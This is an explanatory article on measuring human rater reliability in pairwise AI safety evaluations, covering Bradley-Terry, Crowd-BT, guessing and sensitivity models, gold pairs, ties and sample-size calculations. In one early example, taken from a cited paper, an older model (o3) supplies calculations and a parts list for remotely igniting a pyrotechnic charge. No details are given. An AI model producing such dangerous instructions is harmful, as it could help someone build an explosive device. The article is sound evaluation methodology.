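# Estimating how reliable human raters are in pairwise safety evaluation

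## What pairwise safety comparisons measure and why raters must be measured too

In a pairwise safety evaluation, human raters compare two AI outputs side by side and choose the safer one. The raters may be experts in a field such as medicine, or crowd workers who do short paid tasks online. Each rater makes many choices, and a statistical model uses them to rank the outputs or the AI models that produced them. Developers use the results to compare a new model with an old one and to check their automated graders. But raters differ in care, skill and honesty, and a ranking that ignores those differences can be wrong. Some statistical methods therefore use the same choices to estimate both how safe each output is relative to the others and how reliable each rater is.

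*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) includes a pair of answers that a rater might compare. A user asks for the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The request could come from a fireworks technician or from someone building an explosive device. OpenAI's older model, o3, supplied the calculations and a parts list. GPT-5 declined to give figures, pointed to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the vendor. Most raters would presumably call the second answer safer. Many pairs are much closer, such as when both answers are refusals but one reveals slightly more detail.

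Yuan and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair of answers, in random order and without the models' names. They rated the safety of each answer separately, from 0 to 3, then compared the two side by side and chose which was more helpful and which better balanced helping with avoiding harm. Reviewers rated 90% of the answers from GPT-5's reasoning version as safe, against 85% for o3. The researchers report standard errors, but no rate of agreement between reviewers and no estimate of any one reviewer's reliability.

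In the evaluation for *Command A* (2025), the AI developer Cohere compares two answers and picks the safer one, using quality to decide only when both are equally safe. A panel of AI judges makes these choices and matches human verdicts 77.7% of the time. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of human comparisons, with 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians between answers from 13 models. It reports how much the clinicians agreed as a group on each criterion of the rating form, but nothing about individual clinicians. Such group-level checks are the norm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that practical efforts to deal with uncertainty mostly consist of voting schemes and agreement statistics.

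### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. Each item *i*, which may be a single output or a model represented by its outputs, has an unobserved score *r*ᵢ. The probability that a rater prefers item *i* to item *j* depends only on the gap between their scores, *d* = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of preferring *i* equals the score gap, *d*. With a gap of 0, raters are equally likely to choose either item. A gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so raters choose the higher-scoring item 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

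Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If output A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, the odds for A against C are 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.4 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C. A study can therefore rank many items by comparing only a fraction of the possible pairs. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how the model can be derived from this multiplication rule alone. It traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

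The scores have no zero point. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make identical choices although one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. So in safety work, an item that wins every comparison may still be dangerous. OpenAI's separate 0-to-3 rating measures whether an item is dangerous in itself, which no number of comparisons could settle.

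In its plain form, the model also does not account for differences between raters, which can lead it to rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose that model A scores 1.5 above a reference model and model B scores 2 above it, so B is safer. Careful raters compare A with the reference and choose A 82% of the time, which gives the correct gap of 1.5. But half of the people who compare B with the reference click at random. B then wins only 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 50% = 69% of its comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 0.8 and places B below A. Collecting more votes in the same way would only make this wrong order look more certain.

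Raters can easily end up unevenly spread across models. In the clinical study, each specialty chose the models relevant to its work, so different clinicians assessed different models. If careless raters were instead spread evenly over all pairs, they would shrink the gaps between models but leave their order mostly unchanged.

### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and validity

People use the word "reliable" for four properties that can come apart.

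*Agreement* is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same item. *Consistency* is whether one rater gives the same verdict when a question is repeated, perhaps with the two answers in swapped positions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used a variant of this test in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts that made the same request in different words. It counted ratings within 15 points of each other as consistent and treated a difference of more than 30 points as excessive, a sign that the annotator was reacting to the wording.

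*Accuracy* is the share of gold pairs on which a rater chooses correctly. A gold pair is a comparison whose right answer is known from some source other than the raters under test. *Validity* is whether raters are responding to safety itself.

Two raters who always choose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and would always agree with each other, but their choices would be worthless as a measure of safety. Their accuracy on gold pairs would depend on whether the safer answers happened to be longer. This example is exaggerated, but Elhassan and colleagues found that the answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

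Their study is the best evidence here on validity, because the clinicians both picked the better answer and scored each answer for harmlessness. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties on a coarse five-step scale, and clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as more harmful in only 4.0% of comparisons. When the scores differed, clinicians preferred the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. The ties are the problem, because something other than harmlessness decided those votes and they still counted in the ranking. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, although completeness is not superficial in medicine, where a missing warning can hurt someone.

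The preference and harmlessness measures diverged further at the level of whole models. The most preferred model had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, though the two models were not rated on identical cases.

Measuring raters does not fix a badly chosen question. The models in this field estimate a rater's competence by how closely the rater's choices follow scores that all raters are assumed to share. If those scores mostly reflect polish, the raters who most strongly prefer polish will appear the most competent.

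### Why agreement rates mislead

How often raters agree depends on the pairs as well as on the raters, so it is difficult to identify weak raters just by seeing who disagrees with the others.

In this example, a careful rater follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, and a careless rater does the same except on 30% of comparisons, where they toss a coin. On close pairs, with a score gap of 0.5, a careful rater picks the higher-scoring item 62% of the time. Two careful raters both pick it in 39% of cases and both miss it in 14%, so they agree 53% of the time. On easy pairs, with a score gap of 3, a careful rater picks the higher-scoring item 95% of the time and the careless rater picks it 82% of the time, so a careful and a careless rater agree 79% of the time.

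| Agreement with a careful rater | Close pairs (gap 0.5) | Easy pairs (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 53% (kappa 0.06) | 91% (kappa 0.82) |
| Careless rater | 52% (kappa 0.04) | 79% (kappa 0.57) |

If a study gave its best rater the close pairs and its worst rater the easy ones, the best rater would show 53% agreement and the worst 79%, and the study's managers might well dismiss the better one. Such an assignment can be deliberate, since managers like to send hard cases to their strongest people. It is also very hard to tell the two raters apart using close pairs. Each rater would need to judge about 25,000 close pairs, but only about 70 easy ones, for the difference in agreement to reach twice its standard error.

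Researchers often replace the raw rate with a chance-corrected coefficient such as Cohen's kappa. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each option, then kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C). It equals 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When the answers appear in random positions and raters pick left and right about equally often, C is 0.5 and kappa is 2A − 1. Cohere's figures fit this formula, since 77.7% agreement gives 0.55, the kappa in *Command A*. Kappa corrects for uneven use of the options but not for difficulty, so the kappas in the table mislead just as the percentages do.

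Kappa can also change with how the analyst labels the choices. Suppose two raters each prefer a new model to an old one in 90% of pairs, and agree with each other on 85%. If the analyst records the choices as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. Recording the same choices as "new" or "old" raises chance agreement to 82% and lowers kappa to 0.17.

For these reasons, published agreement figures are hard to interpret. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate how harmful single prompts were and reports a kappa of 0.55 after reducing the ratings to safe or harmful. It attributes this figure to the dataset's deliberate focus on borderline prompts, which a strong automated filter had misclassified. That is plausible, but careless annotators could produce the same number. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians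 agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Their disagreements could reflect hard cases, lapses of attention or different professional standards.

Majority agreement among raters is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, because it often occurs by chance. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowd workers compared each of 50 pairs of answers and could choose either answer or a tie. At least two of the three agreed on helpfulness in 98% of cases. If all three had chosen at random among the three options, at least two would have agreed about 78% of the time.

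Raters who often disagree can still produce a stable ranking. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven raters compared AI-generated videos and agreed on only 66.9% of choices, but their 2,696 votes produced a stable Bradley-Terry ranking of the six video models. With hundreds of votes per model, disagreements over single pairs average out, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

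With three or more raters, an analyst can estimate each rater's accuracy from their agreement rates without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose each question has one right answer out of two, and raters make their errors independently. Two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. To choose between these solutions, the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

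In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a general method for estimating the error rates of clinicians who classify patients when nobody knows the true class. It starts from a guess at each patient's class, estimates every clinician's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. It allows for many categories and for clinicians who make some kinds of mistake more often than others. But it assumes that a clinician's error rates are the same for every patient in a class. In pairwise comparisons, that assumption would again confuse careless raters with close pairs.

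*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to rankings with a method called Crowd-BT. For each rater, it adds to the Bradley-Terry model the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference, and it estimates these probabilities together with the item scores. An unexpected verdict therefore lowers a rater's estimated reliability a good deal on an easy pair but hardly at all on a close one. The method also distinguishes raters who click at random, whose votes drop out of the ranking, from raters who consistently choose the wrong item, whose votes are still informative once reversed. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and colleagues, 2025) also estimates item quality and rater reliability together, and its method gave more consistent rankings than the plain Bradley-Terry model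 on human evaluations of generative AI. Aczel and Theis worked at the time for Mabyduck, a company that offers this kind of ranking and rater assessment.

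## Collecting comparisons so that each rater's reliability can be estimated

A statistical model can't reliably estimate a rater's reliability from a badly planned study. The study must record who made each choice, and it must assign pairs to raters in a way that lets an analyst tell weak raters from hard pairs.

### Overlap between raters

The most direct way to compare raters is to give several of them the same pairs. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three people judged each pair of interfaces and the researchers took the majority verdict. *MASCOT* (2026), a study of AI companions that also covered perceived safety, collected two ratings per pair. When two raters disagree, their votes on that pair alone cannot show which rater is less reliable.

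Models based on Bradley-Terry can estimate reliability with little overlap between the pairs that raters judge. Raters who never see the same pair can still be compared, because their choices affect the estimated scores of the same items. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters who made 4,000 judgments about 100 items. When ten raters judged each of 400 pairs, Crowd-BT put 89% of item pairs in the right order. When one rater judged each of 4,000 pairs, it got 96% right. The correlation between estimated and true reliability was about 0.96 in both designs. The simulation was an easy case, though, since its raters made no more errors on close pairs than on obvious ones. A sensible plan is to spread most comparisons across many pairs and give all raters one small common set for checking their agreement directly.

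However much the raters' assignments overlap, the analyst should fit the model to individual votes. Chen and colleagues also had crowd workers compare the reading difficulty of texts. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave a less accurate ranking than fitting the plain Bradley-Terry model to the raw votes. Majority voting also discards the record of who disagreed.

### Linking the items and the raters

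Suppose that raters compare four answers, A, B, C and D. They split their votes between A and B, and between C and D, but A beats C every time and B beats D every time. If the fitted gap in score between the upper pair (A and B) and the lower pair (C and D) is 2, the model gives each of those wins a probability of 88%. A gap of 4 raises this to 98%, and a gap of 6 to 99.8%. Every increase improves the fit, so the scores have no finite best estimate.

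An analyst can check for this problem by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison. The scores have finite best estimates only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows, a property called strong connectedness. In the example, no arrow leads from A or B to C or D. A single upset, such as one vote for C over A, would add one. Chen and colleagues instead add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against each real item. This keeps the scores finite, but the size of the gap then depends on how much weight the analyst gives the imaginary results. A better solution is to include items of intermediate safety, which sometimes lose to the lower group and sometimes beat the upper one.

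Raters also need to be linked through shared items. Some models give each rater a sensitivity, β, which multiplies the score gap between two answers. Suppose one team compares only medical answers and another compares only answers about cyberattacks. Doubling all the gaps between medical answers while halving the medical team's β would leave every prediction unchanged, so nobody could tell whether the medical raters were less discerning or their answers were closer together. Having both teams judge some of the same items, including at least two with clearly different scores, puts the teams on a common scale.

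### Placement, repeated pairs and gold pairs

The software should randomly place each answer on the left or right, as in *MASCOT*, and record the position. If a new model's answers always appear on the left, a rater who spams by always clicking left will seem to strongly prefer the new model. The order should also vary between raters, because otherwise two raters who always click left will agree on every pair they share. Randomizing each comparison independently still leaves some raters with an uneven split between left and right. In 40 comparisons between an old and a new model, about one rater in twelve would see the new model on the same side at least 26 times. Showing each rater the new model 20 times on each side avoids this.

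Showing some pairs again later with the sides swapped tests whether a rater is consistent. A rater who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time, and one who clicks at random will do so half the time. Careful raters also waver on close pairs, so the repeated pairs should be easy to judge. Raters may remember their first answer, so the two answers may not be independent, but *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* acknowledges that its model treats all comparisons as independent. It is therefore safer to use the second answer only as a consistency check and leave it out when fitting the model.

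A reversed rater, who consistently picks the worse item, passes any consistency test because they make the same choice when a pair is repeated. Researchers can detect these raters with gold pairs, for which the better item is already known. In safety work, they can make a gold pair by copying a sound refusal and adding a usable dangerous detail to the copy.

A few gold pairs can greatly improve a ranking when the average rater is wrong more often than right. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, the average rater chose correctly only a third of the time. Crowd-BT normally starts from the assumption that every rater is reliable, and it ordered 11% of item pairs correctly, almost a perfect reversal of the true ranking. Starting instead from each rater's accuracy on five gold pairs raised this to 90%. When the average rater was right two-thirds of the time, the gold pairs made no difference.

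Five gold pairs can set the starting point, but they are too few to estimate a rater's reliability. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the standard error from five pairs is 18 percentage points. Validating the estimates requires further gold pairs that were not used in the fitting. Chen and colleagues suggest an easier substitute: treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. But the labels on these pairs will include any mistake that most raters share, so they are not independent evidence.

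### Ties

Questions about safety can produce many ties. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each chatted with two anonymous models at once. Participants chose their own topics, then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions. They declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% on the overall winner.

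The researchers suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that open-ended conversations do not reliably reveal differences in safety. The second explanation is plausible, since sports and cooking were among the most common topics. They recommend scenarios built around sensitive subjects or high-stakes advice. Such scenarios would also help to measure raters' reliability, because a comparison with no visible difference in safety reveals little about a rater's ability to spot one.

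HUMAINE handles ties with Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model. For a score gap *d*, the three outcomes have these probabilities:

P(*i* preferred) = e^(*d*/2) / Z  
P(tie) = ν / Z  
P(*j* preferred) = e^(−*d*/2) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, and ν measures how readily people declare a tie. If two items are equally safe, a ν of 3.7 gives 65% ties. At a gap of 2, with the same ν, 40% of judgments favor the safer item, 55% are ties and 5% favor the other item. Of the judgments that are not ties, 88% favor the safer item, as in the plain model. If this model is right, dropping the ties therefore does not distort the estimated gap, but it wastes data, since with 65% ties, 40 comparisons yield only 14 choices.

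HUMAINE estimates one tie parameter, ν, for each question rather than one for each rater. But people differ in how readily they declare a tie. On the overall question, the tie rate was 9.7% among people aged 18–34 and 12.5% among those over 55. A rater who often declares ties may be careful, or may just want to finish quickly.

The alternative is to forbid ties, as Aczel, Theis and their colleagues did in their own study of compressed images. Every comparison then yields a choice, but a rater who sees no difference in safety has to guess or go by something else, such as response length. A reasonable compromise is to require a choice and then ask whether the rater saw a real difference.

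### How many comparisons each rater needs

The number depends heavily on which pairs the rater sees. In the model with a sensitivity β, the rater chooses the higher-scoring item with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)). A rater with a β of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. If the scores are already known, each comparison adds *d*²*p*(1 − *p*) units of statistical information about β. After *n* comparisons at the same gap, the standard error is

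SE(β) = 1 / √(*n* *d*² *p*(1 − *p*))

A wider gap increases the *d*² part of the information, because β then has a larger effect on the odds, but it shrinks the *p*(1 − *p*) part, because the choice becomes more predictable. The table gives the results for 40 comparisons by a rater whose β is 1. The last column shows how precisely the same 40 choices would measure the gap between two items if β were known and the gap were not.

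| Score gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring item | Standard error of β | Standard error of the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.30 | 1.19 |

Moderately easy pairs give the most information about a rater's sensitivity. For a rater who would be right 92% of the time when the gap between two items is about 2.4, that gap is the most informative. The same rater would need nearly 290 comparisons at a gap of 0.5 to match the precision that 40 provide at a gap of 2. Close pairs are best for measuring the items, however. A study that uses only close pairs may rank the items well but provide almost no information about the raters, so it needs a mixture of close and moderately easy pairs.

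Forty well-chosen comparisons can easily distinguish a normal rater from one who clicks at random, but they can't reliably distinguish a β of 1 from a β of 0.7. At a score gap of 2, each of those raters would need about 175 comparisons for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Real studies need somewhat more because they must also estimate the scores.

Crowd studies usually collect too few comparisons from each rater to estimate that rater's reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* lists averages of 33 to 53 comparisons per rater for its crowd datasets, against 261 and 3,332 for two small panels. The figure of 53, for the HUMAINE dataset, is doubtful. The paper counts 1,977 HUMAINE raters, but Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants and 119,890 judgments. That is about five judgments per participant, or one pair of models judged on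 five questions. The 1,977 may be demographic profiles rather than people, because the published comparisons list demographics but no participant ID.

With few comparisons per rater, the paper's method did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model that ignores differences between raters. Priors can stabilize such estimates but don't replace the missing evidence. *MASCOT* limited participants to ten comparisons each to avoid fatigue. That limit is sensible for comparing systems, but even at a gap of 2 it would leave a standard error of about 0.49 for each rater's β. To measure raters, it would be better to bring the same people back for several short sessions.

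Education researchers, who use pairwise comparison to mark students' work, have a similar-sounding rule, but it sets the number of comparisons per item. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) recommend at least 41, where earlier advice ranged from 12 to 37. They simulated how many comparisons per item would bring a standard reliability coefficient within 0.10 of the true reliability without overstating it. The 41 comes from their most demanding case, with 20 items of fairly similar quality. A margin of 0.05 required 72.

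Each comparison involves two items, so 20 items with 41 comparisons each require 410 comparisons in total. Ten raters could make 41 each, or 82 raters could make five each. Both plans satisfy the 41-per-item rule, but only the first provides much information about individual raters.

### Choosing the next rater and pair as results arrive

Researchers can also use the answers collected so far to choose the next comparison. For every combination of two items and a rater, the active version of Crowd-BT calculates how much each possible answer would change the estimates of the two items' scores and the rater's reliability, and weights each change by how likely that answer is. It then selects the combination with the largest expected change, asks that rater to compare those two items, updates the estimates and repeats the process.

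A setting called γ controls how much weight the method gives to learning about the rater. At zero, the method ignores what it could learn about the rater. In simulations with γ at zero, accuracy rose quickly but later fell, because unreliable raters had received many of the pairs. With a very high γ, the method used too much of the early budget on testing raters. Chen and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10.

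They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the comparisons, or about 400 of the 12,728 judgments in the reading-difficulty dataset. Random selection needed 2,150 comparisons to reach the same level, about five times as many as active selection. The target was modest, because the best ranking put 68% of text pairs in the right order and 90% of that is 62%. Active selection also needed fewer comparisons at a stricter target. Reaching 98% of the best accuracy took 1,400 comparisons with γ at 5 and 7,250 with random selection.

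Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, object that this rule is not designed to improve any defined measure of ranking quality. Their method picks the pair and worker expected to most increase the share of item pairs ranked correctly, and never shows a worker the same pair twice. It shifts the budget towards workers who seem reliable. This is efficient for ranking, but workers who start badly may get few chances to correct that impression.

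Active selection also complicates the later analysis. Crompvoets and colleagues warn that some adaptive methods inflate the reliability coefficient. HUMAINE selected the match-ups with the most uncertain outcomes, which favours the close pairs that reveal least about raters. To assess raters, a study should first give each of them a fixed set of moderately easy pairs and use active selection only for the rest.

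### Measuring users who ask their own questions

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. The developer cannot plant gold pairs or repeats, because users write their own prompts. If both answers come from the same model, even an attentive user will favour neither side on average. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should then prefer the stronger model's answer more often than careless users.

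Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Then

P(user prefers the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. After 50 choices, the standard error of a fully attentive user's estimated η would be about 0.26. With a much stronger model and a μ of 0.98, it would be only 0.04. If the models are equally good, the choices provide no information about η.

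The developer needs a separate estimate of μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could have an attentiveness η of 1 with a μ of 0.6, or an η of 0.2 with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of comparisons. An error in μ would shift all users' estimated attentiveness but mostly preserve their ranking.

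They tested the idea by training a model on 50 choices from each of 400 simulated users. With a μ of 0.74, keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 60% to 64%. When the two answers came from the same model, filtering brought no gain. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so the test does not show that real users do.

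The hardest assumption to meet in safety work is that μ is the same for everyone. Two models may differ greatly on dangerous requests and hardly at all on recipes. A user who asks only about recipes would then seem inattentive to safety, even if they read the answers carefully.

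## Choosing a model of rater competence

To measure competence from a rater's choices, an analyst must assume something about how raters make errors. A rater might reverse some verdicts, choose at random when inattentive, or struggle to see small differences in safety. Each assumption leads to a different formula and gives "competence" a different meaning.

All the formulas build on the Bradley-Terry probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), written here as B(*d*).

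### Flipping, guessing and sensitivity

Crowd-BT uses the flip model. The rater gives the Bradley-Terry verdict with probability η and the opposite verdict the rest of the time:

P(rater prefers *i*) = η B(*d*) + (1 − η) B(−*d*)

A rater with an η of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with an η of 0 reverses every verdict. Chen and colleagues attribute values near 0 to malice or to a misunderstanding of the criteria. A rater who knows nothing about the subject would have an η near 0.5.

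η is the probability that a rater agrees with the "true preference", which differs from the rater's accuracy in picking the higher-scoring item. The true preference is itself a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so even a perfect rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring item. When the scores differ by 1, a rater with an η of 1 picks the higher-scoring item 73% of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 picks it 64% of the time.

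The guessing model is the basis of BBQ, the method in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. With probability *q* the rater makes an informed choice, and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

P(rater prefers *i*) = *q* B(*d*) + (1 − *q*) / 2

Here *q* runs from 0, for a rater who always guesses, to 1, for one who never does.

The sensitivity model multiplies the score gap by a factor β:

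P(rater prefers *i*) = B(β*d*)

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this formula from errors of perception. Each time a rater looks at an item, they perceive its score plus random noise, and they choose the item that seems better. They divide the noise by β, so a rater with a higher β perceives scores more precisely. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly B(β*d*). Jin and colleagues call this model HBTL. They represent an adversarial rater as one who perceives the scores with their signs reversed, which is equivalent to a negative β.

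Three methods use the same formula with different restrictions. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces BoRaEM for crowd workers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) present models designed for panels of AI judges. Qian and colleagues' model, BT-σ, divides the gap by a factor σ instead of multiplying it by β.

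| Method | Competence parameter | Range | Value for random choices | Allows a reversed rater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | η | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Yes, below 0.5 |
| BBQ | *q* | 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
| HBTL | β | Any number | 0 | Yes, below 0 |
| BoRaEM | β | −1 to 1 | 0 | Yes, below 0 |
| Judge-aware ranking model | β | Above 0 | Close to 0 | No |
| BT-σ | σ = 1/β | Above 0 | Very large | No |

Values of β from different methods are not comparable, because each method sets the scale of the scores differently. Xu and colleagues set the geometric mean of the judges' β values to 1, so a β of 1 represents a typical judge on that panel. Shejole and colleagues instead fix the spread of the scores and describe a rater with a β of 1 as ideal. In one of Xu and colleagues' panels, the estimates ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. At a score gap of 0.5, the judge with the highest β would pick the higher-scoring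 item 85% of the time, and the judge with the lowest would pick it 51% of the time. The flip and guessing models avoid the problem of scale by assuming that all raters see differences equally well when they are not flipping an answer or guessing.

### Why flipping and guessing are the same model for most raters

The two Bradley-Terry probabilities for a pair add up to 1, so B(−*d*) = 1 − B(*d*). Substituting this into the flip model gives

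η B(*d*) + (1 − η)(1 − B(*d*)) = (2η − 1) B(*d*) + (1 − η)

Let *q* = 2η − 1. Then 1 − η = (1 − *q*) / 2, and the right-hand side becomes *q* B(*d*) + (1 − *q*) / 2, which is the guessing model. Since *q* cannot be negative, the guessing model is the flip model with η restricted to at least one half.

A rater who reverses 20% of verdicts makes the same choices, on average, as one who tosses a coin 40% of the time, because half of the tosses match the Bradley-Terry verdict. These two raters cannot be distinguished from voting data, however much is collected. Qian and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as a mixture of a skilled and a random annotator, a description that is correct only when η is at least one half.

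The restriction matters for reversed raters, because someone with an η of 0.1 would need a *q* of −0.8, which BBQ does not allow. BBQ can only push *q* towards 0 and ignore their votes, whereas Crowd-BT reverses the votes and uses them. An analyst also cannot tell from a *q* near 0 whether the rater clicks at random or consistently picks the worse item. A simple check is how often the rater agrees with the consensus on easy pairs, since a random clicker will agree about half the time and a reversed rater much less often.

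BBQ and the judge-aware model rule out raters who are worse than chance, and this restriction determines which way the ranking runs. In the flip model, reversing the order of all the items and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst again has to assume that most raters do better than chance. HBTL and BoRaEM have the same ambiguity.

### Telling lapses from weak discernment

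The flip and sensitivity models can look almost identical except on very easy pairs. The table compares a rater with η = 0.8 (equivalently, *q* = 0.6) to one with β = 0.5.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring item, flip model (η = 0.8) | Same, sensitivity model (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The first rater never exceeds 80%, however wide the gap, because they reverse a fifth of their verdicts regardless of the items. The second rater keeps improving and reaches 95% at a gap of 6. Telling the two raters apart, with the difference at twice its standard error, would take about 65 comparisons at a gap of 4 and about 3,600 at a gap of 1, and would be practically impossible at a gap of 2.

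Psychologists who study perception have long dealt with the same problem. They call a moment of inattention a lapse. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* assumes, exactly as the guessing model does, that an observer who lapses is right half the time, which lowers the whole accuracy curve towards 50%. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which limits accuracy to 97.5%. It also describes "catch trials", which are so easy that any error on them probably comes from inattention. A safety evaluation can use very easy gold pairs in the same way.

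However, errors on the easiest pairs in a study do not prove that a rater lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that they can also come from low sensitivity, or from a test without easy enough cases. The evidence for lapses is accuracy that stops rising as the pairs become easier. An analyst therefore needs at least two levels of easy pair, such as a refusal paired with an answer that contains one usable dangerous detail, and a refusal paired with complete instructions.

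Choosing the wrong model can make a good rater look less discerning. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs with a gap of 4 and makes only one error, a misclick. The sensitivity model fits this 95% accuracy only with a β of 0.74, so it predicts that the rater will choose the higher-scoring item in 68% of pairs with a gap of 1. The flip model fits the same accuracy with an η of 0.97 and predicts 72%, close to the 73% of a perfect rater.

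The choice also affects the ranking. Suppose a rater votes for the lower-scoring item at a gap of 4. With the parameters in the table, this vote pulls the two scores together nearly nine times as hard in the sensitivity model as in the flip model, which allows for occasional slips and so gives the vote little weight. At a gap of 1, the pull is about the same in both models. The flip model is safer if the vote was a misclick, but if an expert noticed a hazard that everyone else missed, the flip model largely discards a valuable vote. It is worth having someone read the items whenever a normally reliable rater votes for the lower-scoring item across a wide gap.

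A rater can both lapse and have trouble with small differences. Combining the two models gives

P(rater prefers *i*) = *q* B(β*d*) + (1 − *q*) / 2

Here *q* sets the maximum accuracy and β sets how quickly accuracy approaches it. Estimating both requires the same rater to judge close, moderate and very easy pairs. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* fits a similar curve and includes lapse parameters only when they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The same rule is sensible for raters, since few will make enough comparisons to estimate both parameters.

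### Whether flipping suits people better than AI judges

Xu and colleagues argue that flipping is a poor model for AI judges. They say it suits crowd workers, who may answer randomly or maliciously, but that AI judges rarely behave adversarially and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences in quality.

The argument is reasonable about malice, but a flip model does not require malice. With η above one half, it just models occasional guessing. The important thing to test is whether a judge keeps making errors on easy pairs. Requiring β to be positive can also hide problems. Xu and colleagues left one judge out of their confidence intervals because its estimated β was close to 0. The judge may have chosen at random, but a judge that tended to choose the worse answer would also get an estimate near 0.

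The argument against flipping doesn't hold for human raters when their errors have little to do with how close the items are. Crowd workers who are paid per task may stop reading. A tired expert may click the wrong button, and a rater who misreads the question may pick the more harmful answer every time. The sensitivity model better describes a careful rater with limited knowledge, such as a general practitioner who can spot an obviously dangerous dose but not a subtle drug interaction.

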